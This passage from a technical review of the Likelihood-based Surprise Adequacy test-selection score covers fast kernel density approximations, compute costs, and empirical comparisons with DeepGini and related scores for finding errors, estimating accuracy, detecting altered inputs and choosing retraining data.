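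Both shortcuts work well for a single neuron, so they would suit Erdil and colleagues' method, which estimates a separate density for each channel. They don't work for long traces. A grid with only two points per neuron would have 2¹²⁸ points for 128 neurons. Raykar and colleagues guarantee only a bound on the absolute error, which may be far larger than the density itself, since an ordinary trace of 128 neurons can have a density below 10⁻⁹².

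Vanderplas's *Kernel Density Estimation*, the density estimator in scikit-learn, sorts the training points into a tree of nested groups. For each group, it calculates the smallest and largest possible distances from a member to the new point. If the kernel values at these two distances are nearly equal, it adds an estimate for the whole group without evaluating each member. The user sets the allowed absolute or relative error. The documentation for version 0.23.2 gives a default relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸, but the code sets it to zero, so users who want an approximation have to set a tolerance themselves.

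A program that accepts only one bandwidth for all directions can still compute LSA. The tester rescales the traces with the Cholesky factor of their covariance matrix Σ, sets the bandwidth to the Scott factor and adds ½ ln|Σ| to the negative log-density.

Trees lose their advantage in high dimensions because the groups can't be made compact. For independent, normally distributed activations of 128 neurons, two rescaled traces are typically 16 apart, so even a group of 40 traces has a radius of more than 10. A new trace is about equally far from the group's centre. Given only the centre and radius, a member's distance from the new trace could be anything from almost 0 to more than 20, and the kernel values at those two extremes differ by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰. The program therefore has to open every group and compute every distance, in addition to searching the tree. A tree may still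 help if real traces lie near a surface with few dimensions.

**Random features** approximate the kernel between two traces by multiplying cosines of their positions along D random directions and averaging the products. The program can add up the cosines of all training traces in advance and then discard the traces, so the time to score an input no longer depends on n. But the approximation has an absolute error of about 1/√D, however small the kernel value is. For an ordinary trace in the 128-neuron example, the average kernel value, before the constant factor in front, is about 10⁻⁴⁵. With 10,000 directions the error would be about 0.01, so the result would be noise, and half the time it would be negative, leaving the logarithm undefined.

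A hash function can assign traces to buckets so that nearby traces are more likely to share one. The program then looks only in the new trace's bucket and weights each trace it finds to correct for the chance of missing it. It therefore spends most of its time on the traces that contribute most to the sum. *Faster Kernel Matrix Algebra via Density Estimation* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2021) estimates the sum of the kernel values over all pairs of points to within a chosen relative error, in time that grows more slowly than n and in proportion to d. Relative error is the right kind for LSA, but the method estimates a single total for the whole dataset, and a tester needs a separate sum for every new input.

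*Quality And Efficiency in Kernel Density Estimates for Large Data* describes approximations with guaranteed quality that do not depend on the kernel or its bandwidth, which would be convenient for comparing several bandwidths. Before using such a guarantee for LSA, a tester should check whether it limits the relative error.

For long traces, a more promising shortcut is to sum over only the nearest training traces. In the 128-neuron example, the 50 nearest of 5,000 traces supply well over 99% of the density. Fast programs for finding nearest neighbours already exist, but they sometimes miss one, which makes the score slightly too high. Fifty neighbours may not be enough if wider kernels spread the density over many traces, but a tester can check by comparing the shortcut with the full sum on a few hundred inputs.

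A graphics processor can compute the full sum quickly without approximating it. With the dot-product form of the distance, comparing many new traces with all the stored ones is mainly one large matrix multiplication, which these processors do well. Scoring 10,000 texts against the language model's million traces takes about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications, or roughly four seconds at ten trillion a second. The traces have to fit in the processor's memory or pass through it in parts. The instructions for Kim and colleagues' program recommend running TensorFlow on a graphics processor, but this speeds up only the forward passes, because SciPy computes the density on the main processor.

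### Paying again after every retraining

The tester has to repeat the preparation after every retraining, even if the training data have not changed. This usually takes little computation compared with the retraining. Training on an input takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. If training goes through the data 30 times, one more forward pass over the same data adds about 1% to the computation. The added percentage is much larger after a brief fine-tuning, especially if the tester fits the density to the original training data as well as the new examples.

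Weiss and colleagues advise computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the scores, which multiplies the computing time. For ten ImageNet networks, LSA would take about 45 hours on the machine Kim and colleagues used, plus the time to train the networks. Averaging ranks is better than averaging raw scores because each network's scores have their own scale.

A tester who scores many inputs on one unchanged network needs to do the preparation only once. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a program that generates test inputs by trial and error and scores each attempt. At the speed of their rewrite on the laptop, scoring a million candidates against the MNIST network would take about seven minutes with a full fit and less than a minute and a half with a 10% sample.

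## How well the score finds errors and unusual inputs

Testers have used LSA for three purposes: predicting which inputs a network will get wrong, detecting altered inputs, and choosing new data for retraining. A score can do well at one and badly at another. A network may classify a blurred digit correctly and misclassify an ordinary picture of a cat, so an unusual input isn't necessarily an error, and an error isn't necessarily an unusual input. An error can also be useless for retraining, for example if the picture is too damaged to label.

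### Errors in the early studies

In both 2018 and 2023, Kim and colleagues sorted test images by LSA and measured the network's accuracy on the lowest-scoring images, then on larger and larger sets that added higher-scoring ones. Accuracy fell as the sets grew. In 2023, they concluded that surprise can be "a reliable predictor" of whether a network is right.

The falling accuracy means that errors were more common among high-scoring images. It doesn't show whether LSA finds errors better than a score that takes less compute. The obvious alternative is the network's own confidence in its answer. In a literature review, Weiss and colleagues counted 15 papers that had used surprise adequacy in experiments by January 2021. Seven used it as a baseline for a new method, and the new methods generally did better.

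### Against the network's own output

Weiss and Tonella made the comparison with output probabilities in 2022. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a collection of film reviews that the network labels positive or negative. Their main rival to LSA was DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It needs only the probabilities p₁ to p_C that the network assigns to the C classes:

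DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

If a network gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the score is 0.18. If it gives both 0.5, the score is 0.5.

They judged each ordering by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD). Apart from a tiny correction, this is 100% minus the average position of the errors in the list, as a percentage of the list's length. A random order gives about 50%. Even a perfect order stays below 100%, because the errors occupy the first positions in the list. The last row of the table gives an estimate of this maximum, based on the networks' accuracy.

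| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22% | 86.35% | 70.89% | 73.52% |
| DSA | 92.48% | 76.71% | 61.17% | 66.20% |
| MDSA, per class | 89.86% | 64.34% | 56.13% | 65.78% |
| LSA with a Gaussian mixture, per class | 89.59% | 64.06% | 52.69% | 55.95% |
| LSA, per class | 87.47% | 60.99% | 49.77% | 55.83% |
| Perfect order | 99.6% | 95% | 85% | 92% |

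On MNIST, LSA is better than a random order at putting errors first, but much worse than DeepGini. In a list of 10,000 digits, the average error would be at about position 1,250 under LSA and 180 under DeepGini. LSA also took 152 seconds to order the images, while DeepGini took one second. On CIFAR-10, LSA did no better than a random order.

The different ceilings make the columns hard to compare, but we can convert APFD to ROC-AUC. If a share p of the inputs are errors, the average error has other errors ahead of it amounting to p/2 of the list, and correct inputs amounting to (1 − p)(1 − ROC-AUC). Adding these gives its average position, so:

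ROC-AUC = 1 − (1 − p/2 − APFD) / (1 − p)

This gives about 0.88 for LSA on MNIST, 0.62 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on IMDb. The corresponding values for DeepGini are 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78.

The Gaussian mixture, which replaces the KDE with a few bell-shaped clusters per class, improved LSA by two to three points on the three image tasks and hardly at all on the reviews. It was also faster, taking 107 seconds on MNIST. MDSA was faster still and beat plain LSA on all four tasks, so the extra detail in the kernel density did not help find errors here.

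Subtracting the highest probability from 1 worked as well as DeepGini, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between the simple output-based scores. All of these scores beat the surprise scores by large and statistically significant margins, so DeepGini's advantage doesn't depend on its formula.

### Why a rare trace is often a safe one

LSA can rank errors badly even if its density estimate is perfect. Suppose a network has one neuron and two equally common classes. Activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the first class and on 2 for the second. The network predicts the first class for every activation below 1.

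| Activation | Chance that the prediction is wrong | LSA with the exact density | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 47.5% | 0.73 | 0.499 |
| −2.5 | less than 0.1% | 4.04 | 0.002 |

The input at −2.5 is rare, but it lies on the side away from the second class, so the network is almost certainly right. The input at 0.95 is in a region with many inputs, but it is about equally likely to belong to either class. LSA ranks the rare input first, while DeepGini ranks the ambiguous one first. DSA divides by the distance to another class, which gives it some information about the boundary. It did best of the surprise scores in all four tasks.

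LSA should therefore work best when a network's errors are mostly on unusual inputs. That may be true for MNIST, where the networks classified about 99% of the digits correctly and many of the digits they got wrong are probably badly written. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 69% of the images correctly, so they must have failed on many ordinary ones.

### When the test set contains corrupted inputs

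Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison on test sets that mixed ordinary inputs with corrupted ones, such as noisy images or reviews with typos. This could favor LSA, since corrupted inputs should have unusual traces.

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 87.80% | 72.36% | 68.90% | 68.93% |
| LSA with a Gaussian mixture | 69.16% | 63.08% | 50.73% | 57.60% |
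| LSA | 65.13% | 64.26% | 47.28% | 56.14% |

On MNIST, LSA's APFD fell by 22 points, probably because the networks still classified most of the corrupted digits correctly. Their accuracy was 93.7% on the mixed set and 99.2% on ordinary digits, so it must have been about 88% on the corrupted half. If LSA gives the corrupted digits high scores, the top of its list fills with unusual images that the networks classify correctly.

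They used corrupted inputs because they considered adversarial ones unfair to LSA. Many attacks make the smallest change that causes an error, so the model scores the wrong class only slightly above the right one, which DeepGini easily detects. In the original study, DeepGini scored above 98% on MNIST with adversarial images, over 10 points more than with corrupted ones.

On MNIST, the comparison used traces of 1,600 activations, far too many for an accurate density estimate. LSA might have done better with a different layer. The study also covered only classifiers, so it doesn't show whether LSA is useful for networks that output a number, where DeepGini can't be computed.

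### Steering, malware and film reviews

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing tests in 1,640 scenarios. They used 13 networks that classify digits, film reviews or Android apps, or steer a car. Some test sets contained only ordinary inputs, and in others half the inputs were shifted, for example by corruption, attack or the passage of time. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs. The counts below are averages over these four sizes, so they are out of 125.

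The study counted a predicted steering angle as an error if it was off by more than a threshold, and averaged the counts over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. LSA found 45.3 errors on average across the eight steering settings, compared with 38.3 for random selection. It beat random selection in five settings, one of them by less than a tenth of an error. Neuron coverage, the older measure that LSA's inventors had criticised, found 66.1 on average.

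LSA did worse on classification. Across 21 settings, it found an average of 16.5 errors, compared with 15.6 for random selection. It found more errors than random selection in 11 settings, fewer in nine and the same number in one. Over all 22 classification settings, DeepGini averaged 59.1 errors and DSA averaged 105.1.

The averages hide large differences between settings:

| Test set | Random | LSA | DeepGini |
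|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 18.0 | 8.5 | 62.8 |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | 34.8 | 72.3 | 61.3 |
| Film reviews, half attacked | 39.0 | 8.0 | 63.8 |
| Android apps | 0.3 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Android apps, half from another collection | 14.3 | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| Android apps, half attacked | 11.0 | 29.5 | 39.8 |

One network classified all three sets of reviews, and another classified all three sets of apps. LSA beat even DeepGini on the corrupted reviews, but on the attacked ones it found only a fifth as many errors as random selection. It also did worse than random selection on ordinary reviews for all four review networks. This may be because, as in the one-neuron example, the rarest traces come from strongly worded reviews that are far from the boundary and easy to classify.

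LSA was more consistent on the apps, finding more errors than random selection in six of the seven settings and the same number in the other. Its advantage was clearest when half the apps came from another collection or had been attacked, which fits the idea that LSA helps when the inputs that cause errors are also unusual. DeepGini found more errors than LSA even in these settings.

Zhang and colleagues fitted LSA with a KDE but name the layer only in their online repository, so readers of the article can't tell how much the choice of layer contributed to a poor result. They also ran LSA only once per setting because it is deterministic for a given network, so their results don't include the variation between retrained networks.

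Some of the reported numbers are also questionable. The article lists an accuracy of 57% for the attacked apps, which implies that about 43% were errors, yet fewer than 9% of the randomly chosen apps were. DSA's results on ordinary film reviews are surprisingly good, with errors in 123 of the 125 reviews selected for one network. Because there are only two classes, a tester could have got 98% of those reviews right by reversing the network's answers, without any labels. DSA did far worse on the same collection in the 2022 comparison. Anyone relying on these DSA results should first check that no true labels entered the calculation.

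### Models that classify program code

Asgari and colleagues tested LSA on 17 language models fine-tuned for three tasks: detecting clones (pairs of code fragments that do the same thing), security vulnerabilities, and technical debt (code that developers have marked in comments as needing more work). They fitted a separate density for each predicted class but don't say which layer or type of density estimator they used. When a model could assign several labels to one piece of code, they used the most probable label as the predicted class.

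They combined each score with 12 sampling methods rather than just taking the 200 highest scores. Most of these methods favour high scores but include some randomness. One of the best at finding errors was DeepEST, which moves towards inputs similar to those already chosen and also explores at random. The table gives the number of errors among 200 inputs, combined over models and 30 repetitions.

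| Task | Random | LSA | DSA | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 40.6 | 63.0 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 105.6 | 119.3 | 101.8 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 94.8 |

LSA found 55% more errors than random selection on clones and 32% more on technical debt, where it also slightly beat confidence. It gave no advantage on vulnerabilities. Its results on clones varied widely. The middle half spanned about 56 errors, compared with 18 for confidence, so a tester with a single model could do much better or worse than the table suggests.

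Over all tasks, models and budgets, the best scores for finding errors were confidence and the margin between the two most probable classes. LSA and MDSA ranked lower, and the main benefit of LSA in this study was for a purpose other than finding errors.

### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

The 200 most surprising inputs are a bad sample for estimating how often a network fails, because they don't represent the rest. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on the inputs that LSA selected differed from accuracy on the whole test set by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points for random selection.

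Asgari and colleagues avoided this bias by using the score to divide the inputs into groups. Their most accurate method, KCenterHT, spreads a set of centres over the range of scores and assigns each input to the nearest centre. It then draws a random sample from every group and weights the results by group size:

estimated failure rate = Σ_g (N_g/N) · (s_g/n_g)

Here group g contains N_g of the N inputs, and the tester labels n_g inputs from that group and finds s_g failures. If failures are concentrated in some groups, this estimate has lower variance than an estimate from a simple random sample.

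With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was:

| Task | Simple random sample | KCenterHT with LSA | KCenterHT with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Technical debt | 3.4 points | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Vulnerabilities | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |

The error of a random sample shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. To match KCenterHT with LSA, a tester would need about 310 random labels for clones, 370 for technical debt and 260 for vulnerabilities. Most of that saving comes from the grouping, since confidence did almost as well as LSA. Still, LSA and MDSA ranked best of the seven scores for this purpose over all budgets and models.

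The method only needs failure rates to differ between groups, so it would benefit from the scores even if errors were most common among low-scoring inputs, as they may have been for the film reviews.

### Networks adapted to new data

*MetaSel* (2025) tests LSA on 68 image networks trained on clean images and then fine-tuned on corrupted ones. LSA, applied to the deepest layer, is one of ten existing methods in the comparison. The new method, also called MetaSel, trains another network to predict errors from the outputs of both the original and the fine-tuned network.

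The study scored each method by the number of errors it found, divided by the number a perfect selection of the same size would contain. On networks with medium corruption, it compared the methods 92 times, selecting 1% to 10% of the test set. MetaSel came first or tied in every comparison. Among the existing methods, the most frequent winners were one that compares several separately trained networks (43 times) and one that checks the labels of nearby training images (27 times). None of the three surprise scores was the best in any comparison, though DSA did better than LSA and MDSA.

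This is evidence against LSA as a first choice, but it doesn't show how far behind LSA was. The best existing method changed from case to case, so LSA could have come a close second in some of them. Always using the deepest layer may also have hurt its results, because no layer was reliably best in the inventors' experiments.

### Detecting altered inputs

Detecting altered inputs means telling whether an input has been changed, regardless of whether the network still gets it right. In its inventors' early experiments, the score did this almost perfectly when computed from some layers but did little better than guessing when computed from others.

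In their 2021 study of 100 retrained MNIST networks, Weiss and colleagues tested LSA and DSA on adversarial digits and on digits with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast or added marks.

| Altered digits | Score | Mean ROC-AUC | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.023 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.037 |
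| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.014 |

DSA performed better than LSA on average and varied less between networks. Corrupted digits were harder to detect than adversarial ones with both scores, which matters because ordinary users are more likely to send a smudged digit than an adversarial one.

To convert these values into detection rates, suppose the scores of ordinary and altered digits follow two normal curves of equal width, and the tester sets the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary digits. At the mean ROC-AUC of 0.924, LSA would catch about 65% of the adversarial digits. It would catch about 51% with the worst of the 100 networks (0.882) and about 81% with the best (0.963). With the average network, it would catch only 29% of corrupted digits.

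The experiment used equal numbers of ordinary and altered digits, but altered inputs may be rare in practice. If 100 of 10,000 digits were altered, the same threshold would flag 29 of them along with 495 ordinary ones, so about 17 in 18 alarms would be false. LSA could still help choose digits for a person to inspect, but rejecting every flagged digit would mostly reject ordinary ones.

Detecting corrupted digits also doesn't show that LSA can find errors. A flagged digit counted as a correct detection even if the network classified it correctly, but labeling that digit wouldn't help a tester find an error. The study compares LSA only with DSA, so it doesn't show whether a simple output-based score would have detected the changes equally well.

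The adversarial results also assume that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about it can look for changes that fool the network while keeping the density high.

### Choosing data for retraining

To retrain a network, a tester scores a pool of unlabelled inputs, has the highest-scoring ones labelled and trains the network further on them. The 2018 preprint reported that retraining this way could improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is a relative gain, and it doesn't match the preprint's own figures. Accuracy rose from 15.60% to 28.69%, which is a gain of 84%, or 13 percentage points. A final accuracy of 27.69% would give 77.5%, so one digit is probably a misprint. With either figure, the network still misclassified more than 70% of the adversarial examples.

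In the abstract of the 2023 version, Kim and colleagues no longer mention retraining among the results, and they caution against using surprise alone to guide it.

New labelled data usually help a network even if a tester picks them at random, so random selection is the right comparison. In their 2022 study, Weiss and Tonella set aside part of each test set as a pool, added the selected inputs to the training data, retrained the networks and measured accuracy on the rest. The results on the mixed sets of ordinary and corrupted inputs were:

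| Task | Before retraining | After random selection | Further gain with LSA | With the Gaussian mixture | With DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.68% | 95.52% | 0.11 points | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.17% | 75.20% | 0.78 points | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74% | 65.66% | 0.23 points | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| IMDb | 80.28% | 81.45% | 0.20 points | 0.32 | 0.37 |

LSA beat random selection on all four datasets, but most of the improvement came from having more data. On Fashion-MNIST, random selection raised accuracy by three points, and LSA raised it by less than one point more. When both the pool and the final test contained only ordinary inputs, LSA's results ranged from 0.10 points worse than random to 0.23 points better. Weiss and Tonella note that randomness in training had a large effect on the final accuracy, so differences this small may not appear in a single retraining.

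The 2026 results are slightly more favourable. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.46 points with LSA over all 30 settings, compared with 4.04 with random selection. No other method has a higher overall average, although five of the 15 methods were tested only on classifiers. More than half of LSA's average comes from two settings with attacked inputs, where accuracy rose by 37 and 39 points. In one of these, the attacked digits, random selection gained 38.3 points and LSA gained 36.6.

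LSA also no longer leads when we separate the two kinds of task. For classifiers, its average gain was about 4.2 points, behind 4.37 for k-multisection neuron coverage. For steering, it was about 5.2 points, almost level with the best method, which picks representative inputs from clusters. The ranking changed considerably with the number of labels, so small differences in average gain are a weak reason to choose LSA.

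DSA selected the most errors for classifiers in the same study but had the worst retraining results, with an average accuracy loss of 0.28 points. For Android apps from 2019, the network had misclassified every app that DSA selected. Retraining on these apps without the original training data lowered accuracy on the remaining apps by 27.9 points. Retraining on the 125 apps selected by LSA, only about 12 of which were errors, raised accuracy by 0.7 points. A network retrained only on its mistakes can start to misclassify inputs it previously got right, so a tester who retrains on surprising inputs should mix them with ordinary ones.
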